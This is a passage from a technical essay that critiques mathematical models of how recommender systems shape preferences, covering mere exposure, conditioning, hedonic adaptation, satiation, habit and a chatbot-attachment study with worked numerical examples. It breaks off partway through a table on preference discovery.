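The most relevant experiment for recommenders used product images. In *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) invented plausible products that nobody could have seen before. They placed some in contexts that stressed the importance of visual appearance (conspicuous exposure) and others in contexts suggesting that nobody had paid much attention to the design (inconspicuous exposure). Attractiveness ratings rose linearly with the number of exposures, and more steeply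 when the exposure was inconspicuous. On a 7-point scale, Curmei and colleagues give the increase per exposure as 0.2 points for inconspicuous exposure and 0.03 for conspicuous exposure.

Curmei and colleagues describe conspicuous exposure as drawing attention to a product's unfamiliarity, but the experiment drew attention to the product's design. Anyone applying the finding to a service should therefore check whether the page prompts people to judge an item's looks, not whether the item is new to them. Curmei and colleagues also label background listening "conspicuous", although the faster change they suggest for it belongs to the inconspicuous condition.

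Their update rule for mere exposure is:

next p = p + g × (v − p)

The difference v − p is the gap between the item and the person's current preferences, and each exposure closes a fraction g of it. With a single feature, a state of 0.2, an item at 1 and g = 0.1, the first exposure closes a tenth of the 0.8 gap and moves the state to 0.28. The second moves it to 0.352, and the tenth to about 0.72. The tenth exposure adds only 39% as much as the first, whereas Hekkert and colleagues found a straight line. The curve and the line would be hard to tell apart over a handful of exposures.

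Multiplying the rule by v gives the change in the person's rating of that same item, leaving out noise:

change in rating = g × (squared length of v − current rating)

The squared length of an item vector is the sum of its squared entries. The film (1, 0.5) from the first section has a squared length of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The viewer with state (0.8, −0.2) rates it 0.7, so one exposure with g = 0.1 raises the rating by 0.055. But a strong fan with state (2, 1) rates the same film 2.5, which is above 1.25, so the rule lowers that rating to 2.375 after one viewing and 1.69 after ten. The rule is meant to express that familiarity breeds liking, yet it predicts that strong fans will like the film less with each viewing. A modeller who doesn't believe this has to change the rule or rescale the item vectors.

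The formula also shows that a modeller can't calculate g from an experiment without knowing how far the rating is below the level at which it would stop rising. If the gap is 2 points, an increase of 0.2 points means g = 0.1, and the conspicuous condition's increase of 0.03 points means g = 0.015. If the gap is 4 points, both values of g halve.

Several findings conflict with the rule. Under the rule, repeated exposure to an item moves its rating steadily towards the squared length and never past it, so the rating cannot follow an inverted U. The rule also gives the largest increases to the items a person likes least, because their ratings have furthest to rise. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite experiments in which exposure raised liking more for neutral and pleasant stimuli than for unpleasant ones. In their own experiments, exposure also made people's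 evaluations more extreme, whereas the rule moves people who love an item and people who hate it towards the same rating.

Another result from Mrkva and Van Boven fits the rule surprisingly well. They independently varied how often people saw an image and how often they saw the other images around it. When an image appeared nine times, people liked it more if the other images appeared fewer times than that, and the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. They also compared older experiments with Chinese characters. On a scale from −3 to 3, characters shown nine times had an average rating of 0.77 when others appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. They advise caution about this comparison because the numbers come from different experiments.

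In the update rule, relative exposure matters because every new item pulls the state away from the earlier ones. If a recommender shows two items in a long random sequence, and the items have length 1 and no features in common, the average rating of each settles at its share of the exposures. An item shown three times as often as the other averages 0.75, and an item shown a ninth as often averages 0.10.

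The drawback of this property is that each exposure to one item shrinks the person's rating of every unrelated item by the fraction g. With g = 0.1, watching ten cooking videos would reduce a football fan's liking for football by 65%. Spillover to similar items is also an extra assumption, because Zajonc's hypothesis concerns the specific item a person has encountered, whereas recommenders mostly show people new items that resemble ones they have already seen.

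### Operant conditioning

In a classic experiment, B. F. Skinner put a hungry rat in a box with a button. Pressing the button released food, and a rat that did not press it got a small electric shock. The rat pressed more and more often. Curmei and colleagues apply the same idea to recommendations, with good and bad surprises in place of food and shocks. They call the effect of a bad surprise negative reinforcement, but psychologists usually call it punishment. Psychologists use "negative reinforcement" for behaviour that becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, as when the rat presses the button to escape the shock.

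Of the experiments Curmei and colleagues found, the closest to a recommender is a simulated shopping task from 2011. Fagerstrøm, Arntzen and Foxall varied price, shipping cost and delivery time between two online shops, and a significant fraction of the participants followed these incentives. This is weak evidence that rewards change preferences, because someone with a fixed preference for cheap, fast delivery would also choose the shop that offers it. A better test would make the two shops identical afterwards and check whether people still favoured the one that had offered better terms.

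Curmei and colleagues themselves call the step from behaviour to preferences challenging. A rat that presses a button more often may have learned what it does without coming to like pressing it. A person may likewise open an app more often because it occasionally shows something wonderful, without liking its usual content any more than before. A modeller could avoid the difficulty by defining the preference state as a tendency to choose. The model would then predict clicks, but nobody could use it to judge whether people enjoy what they click on.

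They also admit that their notion of a baseline comes from elsewhere. In their rule a person compares each item with their own past ratings, which is closer to Harry Helson's work of the 1940s on adaptation levels than to Skinner's. The update rule is:

next p = p + g × |s| × (sign of s × v − p)

The surprise s is a number between −1 and 1. Its size |s| determines how far the state moves, and its sign determines whether the state moves towards the item vector v, after a pleasant surprise, or towards −v, after a disappointment.

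The model finds the surprise by comparing the current rating r with a discounted average a of the person's earlier ratings. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how quickly old ratings lose weight. With a factor of 0.5, the most recent earlier rating counts twice as much as the one before it and four times as much as the one before that. If the person's only earlier ratings were −0.3 and then −0.6, the average is (0.5 × −0.6 + 0.25 × −0.3) / 0.75 = −0.5.

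The formula that Curmei and colleagues print for the surprise is arctan(a − r), and it has two errors. It subtracts the current rating from the average, so an item that is better than expected gets a negative surprise and the person turns against it, the opposite of what their prose describes. They also state that the arctangent maps the difference to the range from −1 to 1, but its actual range is from about −1.57 to 1.57. The web version of the paper contains the same formula, and Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints it unchanged. A corrected form is:

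s = (2/π) × arctan(r − a)

where π is the number 3.14159. Suppose the state is 0.5, the item is 1, the rating is 0.5 and g = 0.1.

| Average of earlier ratings | Corrected surprise | New state, corrected formula | New state, printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the item is better than expected) | +0.5 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 1.5 (the item is worse than expected) | −0.5 | 0.425 | 0.539 |

In the first row, the corrected rule moves the state by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025. The printed formula would make the person like the item less because it exceeded their expectations. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since Curmei and colleagues describe a simulated user whose first surprise is positive because the expected rating is 0. That starting value also fills a gap in the formula, which divides zero by zero when there are no earlier ratings to average. A simulation built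 from the printed equation needs all three changes.

The corrected rule still treats good and bad surprises unequally. In the table, the disappointment moves the state by 0.075, three times as far as a pleasant surprise of the same size, because a person who already likes an item is closer to v than to −v. Curmei and colleagues noticed this imbalance in their simulations and suggest making the surprise term less steep for negative values.

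The imbalance matters even when the content stays the same, because noise in the ratings also counts as surprise in the model. When positive and negative surprises of equal size are equally common, their average effect is −g × |s| × p, which shrinks every preference towards zero. In the example, the changes of +0.025 and −0.075 average to −0.025. The rule therefore predicts that people who rate erratically gradually lose their preferences. Curmei and colleagues cite no evidence for this prediction.

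Moving towards the item's exact opposite is also a strong assumption. Suppose the film (1, 0.5) disappoints a viewer because the acting is bad. The item vector has no entry for acting, so the rule moves the viewer's state towards (−1, −0.5), a dislike of both action and romance. How much this matters depends on what the item vectors describe. A modeller could weaken the assumption by moving the state towards zero instead of −v.

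### Hedonic adaptation

Curmei and colleagues introduce this effect with a study of lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents. They summarise it as finding that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness, but this overstates the result. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, who published the study in 1978 (Curmei and colleagues cite a 1971 chapter), found that the lottery winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group, but that the accident victims were clearly less happy. The researchers compared different groups and did not track whether anyone's happiness returned to a baseline. Curmei and colleagues also mention a review that found support for adaptation to imprisonment and higher income, but inconclusive evidence for adaptation to noise.

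More relevant to recommenders are the experiments on small pleasures that they collected, all with happiness ratings on a 100-point scale:

| What people experienced | Period | Fall in happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they had chosen and put on an everyday object | 3 days | 4.5 points |
| An image from a web search | 6 intervals of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points, depending on sentimental value |
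| A painting | 3 exposures of 15 seconds | about 12 points |
| A song | from 10 seconds in to 1 minute in | 15 points |

The songs lost 0.3 points per second and the stickers 1.5 points per day, so the songs faded more than 10,000 times as fast. One process with one speed is unlikely to explain both. Some of these declines may be satiation, which wears off with rest. The title of the paper on the painting experiment includes the word "satiation". A fall in enjoyment is compatible with both satiation and a return to a baseline. Stronger evidence for a baseline would come from people who start below it and whose enjoyment rises even though what they get doesn't improve.

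The update rule is the simplest of the three:

next p = p + g × (b − p)

The new symbol b is the baseline, a fixed preference state to which the person returns. With a baseline of 0.2, a current state of 0.9 and g = 0.1, the next state is 0.83, and after ten rounds the state is 0.44. At this speed, the distance to the baseline halves about every seven rounds. Curmei and colleagues use a slower speed of 0.01 in their simulations, so halving the distance takes 69 rounds.

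The item vector v does not appear in this rule, so the rule does not fit the experiments well. It describes how a changed taste wears off, whereas the experiments measured how enjoyment of a new thing wears off. If someone's preferences are at their baseline when they get a sticker, the state p equals b, so b − p is zero and nothing changes. The model then predicts that the person will be just as happy with the sticker after three days as at the start, but in the experiment, happiness fell by 4.5 points. The rule produces a decline only if something else has first pushed the person above their baseline for stickers.

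The rule also updates preferences once per recommendation, however much time passes between recommendations. Someone who watches 30 videos in an evening moves 30 steps closer to the baseline, then gets no closer during a month off. This is reasonable for mere exposure, because there is no exposure during the break. But if people return to a baseline regardless of what they see, they should also return to it when they see nothing. A modeller with timestamps could instead let the distance to the baseline shrink by a fixed fraction per day.

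### Combining the rules

Curmei and colleagues add up the changes from the three effects, each with its own speed. Continuing the earlier example, suppose the state is 0.5, the item is 1 and the baseline is 0.2, with speeds of 0.1 for mere exposure, 0.1 for operant conditioning and 0.01 for hedonic adaptation.

| Effect | The state moves towards | Fraction of the distance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
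| Mere exposure | the item, 1 | 0.10 | +0.050 |
| Operant conditioning after a surprise of +0.5 | the item, 1 | 0.05 | +0.025 |
| Operant conditioning after a surprise of −0.5 | the item's opposite, −1 | 0.05 | −0.075 |
| Hedonic adaptation | the baseline, 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

After the pleasant surprise the new state is 0.5 + 0.050 + 0.025 − 0.003 = 0.572. After the disappointment it is 0.472, because the disappointment lowers the state by more than the added familiarity with the item raises it. With a surprise of only −0.2, familiarity would have the larger effect and the state would rise to 0.517.

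Curmei and colleagues prove that the preference state stays bounded under any such combination, as long as the three speeds add up to at most 1. No sequence of recommendations, however long or one-sided, can then make someone's preferences grow without limit.

The proof uses the fact that an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Each rule moves the state part of the way towards a target, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the targets. If the old state and all the targets are between −1 and 1, every later state is too. With several features, the range becomes the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the relevant points. Curmei and colleagues take the hull of the starting state, the item vectors and their opposites, and argue that the state can never leave it.

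This argument needs two repairs. One is to add the baseline to the list of points. If a person starts at 0, all items lie between −1 and 1, and the baseline is 3, hedonic adaptation carries the state past 1 towards 3, out of the region that the proof describes. With the baseline added, the region covers this case and the state is still bounded.

The other repair concerns the surprise, which the proof assumes never exceeds 1 in size. The printed arctangent can reach 1.57. If operant conditioning acts alone with a speed above about 0.64, a large surprise can therefore move the state past its target, so that the new state is no longer an average of the old state and the target. The corrected formula prevents this. The conclusion would hold without the correction, but with a looser limit. An overshoot leaves at most 57% of the old state, with its sign reversed, and adds at most 1.57 times the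 length of the longest target. A state that starts close enough to zero therefore never gets further from zero than about 3.7 times that length. At the speed of 0.1 used in the simulations, the state never overshoots.

The result also applies only to the rules without random changes. In their simulations, Curmei and colleagues add a normally distributed random change to the state in every round. Because this change has no maximum size, the state could exceed any fixed limit, although the rules usually pull it back when it strays.

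What keeps the state bounded is the "− p" in all three rules, and no psychological finding put it there. Without it, the mere-exposure rule would be p + g × v, and showing one item again and again would raise its rating by the same amount for ever. But the "− p" is also the reason why strong fans cool and why cooking videos reduce the liking for football. A modeller who wants to keep unrelated tastes intact can move the state only along the item vector:

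next p = p + g × (1 − current rating / squared length of v) × v

The rating of the item shown then changes exactly as before. The viewer with state (0.8, −0.2) moves to (0.844, −0.178) and still rates the film 0.755. Ratings of items that have nothing in common with the film do not change. However, the averaging argument no longer applies, so the modeller would need another proof that preferences stay bounded, and strong fans would still become less enthusiastic.

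### What the rules leave out

Curmei and colleagues list several omissions in their model, including the difference between exposure and consumption. In the model, a recommender shows one item per round and the person reacts to it, but on a real page a person may see twenty titles and open one. Seeing a title is enough for mere exposure, but a film is unlikely to disappoint someone who scrolled past it. Curmei and colleagues suggest a more general model that includes the probability of consuming an item and gives exposure and consumption separate strengths. In such a model, the nineteen unopened titles would change the state only through mere exposure.

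The rules also assume that people start with a preference about everything, including things they have never come across, because the rating formula returns a number for any item vector. The model can represent someone who has never heard jazz as liking it, disliking it or being indifferent, but it can't represent them as not yet knowing. If they try jazz and discover that they love it, this looks the same in the model as a change in taste.

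Item vectors stay fixed too. Curmei and colleagues defend this for systems that describe items by stable features such as genre or length, and as an approximation for systems that update their item vectors less often than their user vectors. Fixed vectors are harder to defend for a news topic or a running joke, which can mean something different after a month. If the topic changes but its vector stays fixed, people's new reactions will look like a change in their preferences. Curmei and colleagues also warn that learning item vectors from ratings can bias them, because the ratings come from people whose preferences were changing at the time.

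## Modelling satiation, recovery and habit

None of these three rules on its own describes a listener who is tired of a song tonight but will enjoy it again next month. The listener's taste in music stays the same while their recent exposure to the song changes. Models of satiation and habit therefore keep a separate running total of past consumption, called a stock, which grows with each use and shrinks over time. Depending on the model, a larger stock makes people enjoy the next use less or want it more.

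### Satiation as a stock

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give every option its own satiation level, which follows two equations:

next satiation = γ × (satiation + consumption) + noise

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

Consumption is 1 if the person consumes the option in this period and 0 if not. The base enjoyment b is what the person gets from the option with no satiation. The retention γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of satiation that remains in the next period. The sensitivity λ determines how much satiation reduces enjoyment. Satiation is zero until the person first tries the option.

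Suppose a song has a base enjoyment of 8, a sensitivity of 4 and a retention of 0.5, and there is no noise. The listener plays it four times in a row and then stops.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the song | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Satiation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.234 |
| Enjoyment of a play in this period | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 6.13 | 7.06 |

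Satiation is slightly higher in the fifth period than in the fourth, because the fourth play only starts to count in the fifth. Each period of rest then halves it. If the listener had kept playing the song, satiation would have approached 1 and enjoyment would have approached 4.

The retention γ determines both how enjoyment falls and how it recovers. The first repeat lowers enjoyment by λγ, here 2 points, and endless repetition lowers it by λγ / (1 − γ) in total, here 4 points. The ratio of these two losses gives γ, so a modeller can predict the recovery from the decline alone. If enjoyment falls by 2 points, then 1, then 0.5, the model predicts that each period of rest restores half of the lost enjoyment. If listeners take much longer to recover, the model is wrong, even if it fits the decline well.

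A model with a satiation stock also predicts that people enjoy a series more in rotation with others than in one block. Ratings from the less frequent readers in the comics experiment fit this prediction. The model cannot reproduce the daily readers' possible preference for blocks, because λ is never negative.

### When to bring an item back

A static system would play the listener's favourite song every time. Suppose there are four slots and two songs. Song A is the song described above, and song B has the same retention and sensitivity but a base enjoyment of only 4.5.

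| Schedule | Enjoyment in each slot | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A | 8, 6, 5, 4.5 | 23.5 |
| A B A B | 8, 4.5, 7, 3.5 | 23 |
| A A B A | 8, 6, 4.5, 6.5 | 25 |

A system that accounts for satiation can still miss the best schedule. A greedy system, which picks whatever the listener would enjoy most right now, plays A three times, after which the songs are tied at 4.5, so it also gets 23.5. Playing B in the third slot loses half a point there but gains 2 points in the fourth, because the listener has had a break from A. Simple alternation does worse than never switching, since B isn't enjoyable enough to fill half the slots.

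Liu and colleagues use an example of this form to show that greedy choice can fail. They also prove that, without noise, greedy choice is optimal when all options have the same base enjoyment, retention and sensitivity. It then cycles through the options in turn, so the system doesn't need to know the three values. With unequal options the system has to plan, but ten songs and twenty slots allow 10²⁰ schedules. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest planning a few slots at a time, and prove a limit on how much this can lose. In the example, planning two slots at a time finds the schedule worth 25.

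The best schedule also depends on how past consumption fades. Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, make enjoyment depend on the share of all past choices that went to an option. In the version with the strongest fatigue:

enjoyment = base enjoyment × (1 − share of past choices)

With two options worth 10 and 1, a greedy person ends up choosing the better one ten times out of eleven, at which point both give the same enjoyment, 0.91. Choosing each half the time gives 5 and 0.5, an average of 2.75, which is about three times as much. But recovery in this model slows as past choices accumulate. One night without pizza noticeably lowers pizza's share after ten dinners but hardly changes it after a thousand. The model therefore suits lasting boredom better than fatigue that wears off within a week. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also consider giving older choices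 less weight, which would make a rest count for more.

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) points out that services commonly treat the number of times a person plays a song as a measure of how much they like it, and overlook that repetition also satiates. In the example, such a service would assign the most confidence to the listener's liking for song A after the fourth play, when the listener would enjoy it least.

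Online shops face a similar problem when they keep recommending what a customer has just bought. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict the time until the customer's next purchase and uses this to recognise when interest has ended. In a live comparison with users, it increased both clicks and sales. This is good evidence for pausing recommendations of a product after someone buys it, but weaker evidence that satiation is the reason, because someone who has just bought a kettle isn't tired of kettles but doesn't need another.

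### Habit as a stock that raises demand

People also return to things because they have consumed a lot of them. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed Stigler and Becker's idea of consumption capital into a full model of this. Leaving out an optional term for spending on getting rid of the habit, and writing it in periods instead of continuous time, the stock follows:

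next stock = (1 − δ) × stock + consumption

With a depreciation rate δ of 0.5, this stock is always twice the satiation level in the previous model, but here a larger stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, the extra utility from one more unit now. In a harmful addiction it also lowers the person's overall utility, so a heavy smoker feels worse than a light one but gains more from the next cigarette. Becker and Murphy link these two effects to what experimenters call reinforcement and tolerance.

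The person in this model looks ahead, so a larger stock of past consumption has two opposing effects when the habit is harmful. It raises the marginal utility of consuming now, but it also raises the future harm. Past consumption increases present consumption only if the first effect is larger. This is more likely when the person cares little about the future or the stock fades quickly, because future harm then has less weight in the decision.

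If the effect is strong enough, small differences between people grow. When utility and earnings are quadratic functions, Becker and Murphy find that consumption is a straight-line function of the stock. For illustration, let δ be 0.5 and

consumption = 0.75 × stock − 0.5, but never below zero.

At a stock of 2, the person consumes 1 unit, which exactly replaces what fades. If the stock starts above or below 2, its distance from 2 grows by a quarter each period. Someone who starts at 2.2 consumes more and more, and someone who starts at 1.8 eventually stops. Becker and Murphy call such a point an unstable steady state and use it to explain why few people smoke only a little, and why a stressful period can leave someone with a lasting addiction.

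Here the effect of a pause depends on the person's stock, whereas in the satiation model any pause makes the next helping more attractive. If a person with a stock of 3 abstains for one period, the stock falls to 1.5, which is below 2, so they resume at a lower level and then taper off to nothing. A person with a stock of 5 who does the same still has 2.5 and relapses.

Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts that people cut down as soon as they learn of a future price rise, because a weaker habit will be better to have once the price goes up. Someone who follows habit without foresight would cut down only when the price changed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier evidence for this prediction was "very fragile", and tests it again using cigarette taxes that US states had enacted but not yet introduced. Consumption fell after the announcements, so smokers seem to look ahead. This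 does not establish the whole theory, because a person can foresee a price rise and still fail to stick to a consistent plan. A modeller can also include the stock of past consumption without assuming that people look ahead.

### One fall in enjoyment, two possible causes

Baucells and Sarin (2007) combine satiation and habit in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*. In their model, people judge consumption against a habit level, a running average of their past consumption, whereas Curmei and colleagues' rule for hedonic adaptation uses a fixed baseline.

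next habit level = α × consumption + (1 − α) × habit level

next satiation = γ × (satiation + consumption − habit level)

enjoyment = v(satiation + consumption − habit level) − v(satiation)

The parameter α sets how fast people get used to things, and the function v converts amounts into utility. In their numerical examples, Baucells and Sarin use the square root for gains and −2.25 times the square root for losses, so falling short of the habit level hurts more than exceeding it pleases. The model reduces to satiation alone when α and the initial habit level are both zero, and to habit alone when γ and the initial satiation level are both zero.

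These equations show that a modeller could easily confuse satiation with habit. For example, suppose one person has only satiation (γ = 0.125), another has only habit (α = 0.5), and each has just had one unit for the first time.

| | Sated person | Habituated person |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the first unit | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoyment of a second unit straight away | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feeling if they go without it | 0 | −1.59 |
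| Willingness to pay for it | 0.71 | 2.30 |
| Enjoyment of a unit after skipping one period | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Willingness to pay after skipping one period | 0.88 | 1.99 |

Willingness to pay is the difference between having the unit and going without it, and was 1 for both people at the start. A study that measured only enjoyment would find the same decline in both people and almost the same recovery after a pause. But the sated person wants the second unit less than the first, while the habituated person wants it more than twice as much. The pause increases the sated person's desire and reduces the habituated person's. To distinguish the two causes, researchers therefore need to ask people what they would give up for another unit, or how much they miss it during the pause.

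The length of the break can also help distinguish satiation from habit. Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to work mainly over short periods and habit over longer ones. If so, a week's break might remove almost all of a person's satiation while leaving a habit nearly intact.

When both processes operate, going without can push satiation below zero, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. In their example, a person has 100 units to consume and wants the most enjoyable single moment possible. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the best plan is to consume 26 units, abstain for four periods and then consume the remaining 74. The final moment is worth 12, compared with 10 for consuming everything at once. But the plan is much worse overall, because the person feels deprived while waiting, and the total across all periods is only about 6.4.

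The combined model also produces mixed schedules. In one example, a person chooses between two cuisines for ten dinners. With habit alone, the best plan is to eat the preferred cuisine every night, and with satiation alone it is to alternate almost throughout. With both, the person alternates for the first six dinners and has the preferred cuisine for the last four. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, the published version of the model, presents this trade-off between variety and acquired habits as one of the model's unique features.

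### Habits for sugar in cereal purchases

A shopper may develop a habit for sugar rather than for a particular cereal. A model with a separate habit stock for each product would then not capture how the habit continues when the shopper switches to another sugary brand. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, therefore models habits for characteristics. Each product is a bundle of measured characteristics, and utility depends on the amounts consumed now and on the amounts of the habit-forming characteristics consumed in the previous period.

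Auer gives an example with two periods and one habit-forming good, sugar. With current consumption z and previous consumption h, utility is

3z − z²/2 + zh/2 − 3h²/8

The term zh/2 represents habit, because it makes sugar more valuable to someone who had more of it last time. At a price of 1 in both periods and with no initial habit, the person consumes 2 units and then 3. A tax of 0.3 that applies only in the first period reduces this to 1.8 and then 2.9. A static model fitted to the first period would correctly predict the fall of 0.2 but no effect once the tax expires, so it would miss a third of the total reduction.

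The habit also makes the price differ from the value of present enjoyment. In the taxed period the person pays 1.3 for the last unit, of which 1.2 is for its present enjoyment and 0.1 for its effect on the next period. An analyst using a static model would attribute the whole 1.3 to present enjoyment. If consuming sugar today made it less enjoyable tomorrow, the analyst would instead underestimate present enjoyment.

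Auer uses a revealed-preference test to find out whether such a model is needed to explain real purchases. Auer checks whether any concave utility function, in which extra amounts bring less and less benefit, could have made a household's purchases the best available at the prices it paid. This does not involve fitting a particular equation. The data cover cereal purchases by 2,282 US households in 2010 and 2011, with 23 characteristics per product. Auer treats sugar and sodium as habit-forming.

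| Model | Households that pass |
|---|---|
| Characteristics without habits | 52.37% |
| Habits for sugar only | 54.60% |
| Habits for sodium only | 54.65% |
| Habits for sugar and sodium | 54.69% |
| Habits for all 23 characteristics | 54.69% |

With habits for sugar and sodium, the model can explain another 53 households, or 2.3% of the sample. Auer stresses that all the changes go in this direction and reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. However, the model without habits is a special case of the model with them, so no household could have changed in the other direction. The p-value is therefore not evidence for or against habits. A more useful comparison would be with an equally flexible model whose extra terms are unrelated to past consumption.

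We also can't estimate from the 53 households how wrong a static valuation would be. Many combinations of present enjoyment and habit are compatible with the same purchases, so the test usually cannot separate the two. Auer does measure how far behaviour is from passing the test. Most households whose prices fit the characteristics come close even without habits, and closer when habits are allowed. Most failures instead occur because the prices do not fit a sum of values for the 23 characteristics. Those misfits are often small too, typically less than a dollar for a household that spends about $22 on cereal per period.

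The test also does not distinguish habit from satiation. Auer leaves open whether past consumption raises or lowers the value of present consumption, so a household that tires of sweet cereal could pass the test for the same reason as one that craves it. Short-lived effects are hard to see because the median period is 98 days long, and satiation that lasts only a few days would begin and end within it. Households may also store cereal, so they may not eat it in the period when they buy it.

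### Liking and wanting

The habituated person in the table enjoys the second unit less than the first but wants it more. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek or continue it "wanting". In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between liking and wanting in people who talked to a chatbot repeatedly.

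They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. 89% of participants completed the 21-session programme. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

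The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | When | Difference between versions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After each conversation | 11 points at first, 4 by session 20 | −0.17 per session for relationship-seeking, +0.19 for relationship-avoiding |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | 6.0 points on average | +1.92 per week overall, steeper for relationship-seeking |
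| Feeling understood and connected | Weekly | 10.3 points on average | −1.70 per week overall, steeper for relationship-seeking |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | Before and after | 5.8 points at the end | No weekly measurements |

Enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions fell while sadness about parting rose. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as liking diverging from wanting. The fall in enjoyment is convincing because it comes from about 20 ratings per person and enjoyment of the other versions rose. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable, so people were not giving lower marks to everything.

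The evidence for rising wanting is weaker. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a gradually growing attachment. Sadness also increased for every version, and the extra increase for relationship-seeking versions was small and only just statistically significant. The wish for future companionship is closer to wanting, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. But this wish was measured only twice, so it has no time course to compare with that of enjoyment, and it concerns AI companionship in general, not the particular chatbot.

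Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23.0%, sadness about parting rose while liking fell, a combination that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. Both rose for 45.2%, both fell for 18.1%, and liking rose while sadness fell for 13.8%. These figures include people who talked to relationship-avoiding versions. Overall, sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so 28% would have shown the dependency combination if the two trends had been unrelated. The actual share was lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together. The combination was more common with relationship-seeking versions, by about one additional person in 23.

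These results rule out using one number to measure both liking and wanting. If enjoyment and desire both rise with a single utility, computed as the preference state times the item vector, they can never move in opposite directions. But a model can still derive two separate outputs from a single hidden state. In Baucells and Sarin's equations, raising only the habit level reduces enjoyment from 1 to 0.71 and increases willingness to pay from 1 to 2.30.

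Even this solution has trouble with the full experiment, in which enjoyment and sadness both rose with the relationship-avoiding versions but diverged with the relationship-seeking ones. One habit level that always lowers enjoyment and raises desire cannot produce both patterns. A model could add a second state, perhaps for growing familiarity, or let the chatbot's style change how the one state affects enjoyment. Measuring again after a break would help decide between these options. With one state, enjoyment and desire must return to their starting levels together, while two states could recover at different speeds.

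### Choosing between a stock and a moving vector

The rules of Curmei and colleagues change the preference state itself, whereas a stock adds a temporary effect to an unchanged state. A modeller can choose between them by looking at what happens when the person consumes nothing. Under mere exposure or operant conditioning, the preference state stays where the last item left it, while a stock fades with time. If ratings return to their earlier level after a break without any new recommendations, that is evidence for a stock.

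Baucells and Sarin suggest raising the retention to the power of the elapsed time, so that the stock fades with time rather than with each recommendation. If half the satiation remains after a day, 71% (0.5^0.5) remains after half a day, and less than 1% remains after a week.

One stock per item works for songs, which people play many times, but not for films, which most people watch once. For films it makes more sense to follow Auer and attach the stock to features. With item vector v and preference state p, a simple version is:

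next stock = γ × (stock + v)

utility = p · v − λ × (stock · v)

The viewer with state (0.8, −0.2) rates the film (1, 0.5) at 0.7. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, one viewing creates a stock of (0.5, 0.25) and lowers the film's rating to 0.575. The rating of a pure action film (1, 0) falls from 0.8 to 0.7, although the viewer has never seen it, and a film with no features in common keeps its rating. After one period of rest, each rating recovers half of its loss. The item vectors should have no negative entries, because otherwise watching one film would make its opposite more attractive.

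A fading stock of past consumption can represent a lasting change in taste only if the person's own consumption keeps renewing it, as in Becker and Murphy's unstable case. Modelling someone who comes to love jazz and still loves it after a year without hearing any requires a lasting change in the preference state itself. A model can include both a slowly changing state for taste and a quickly fading stock for recent consumption, but separating their effects requires data with both repeated use and long breaks.

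## Modelling people who are still finding out what they like

Someone who plays far more jazz than a year ago may have enjoyed it all along and found that out only by listening. In this case, called preference discovery, the person's enjoyment of each option is fixed, but they start with a guess about it and choose based on that guess. A model of discovery therefore has to represent expected and actual enjoyment separately, which the rules of Curmei and colleagues do not do.

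### Learning from surprise

The simplest model keeps an estimate of how much the person will enjoy each option and corrects it after each trial:

next estimate = estimate + learning rate × (enjoyment − estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a diner's usual restaurant is worth 0. The diner has never eaten Thai food and expects a Thai meal to be worth −1, but each one is worth 1. The table shows the diner's estimate under two kinds of learning rate, and the probability that the diner picks Thai food next time, calculated with the logistic rule.

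| Thai meals so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, learning rate always 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Probability of picking Thai | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Estimate, learning rate 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability of picking Thai | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

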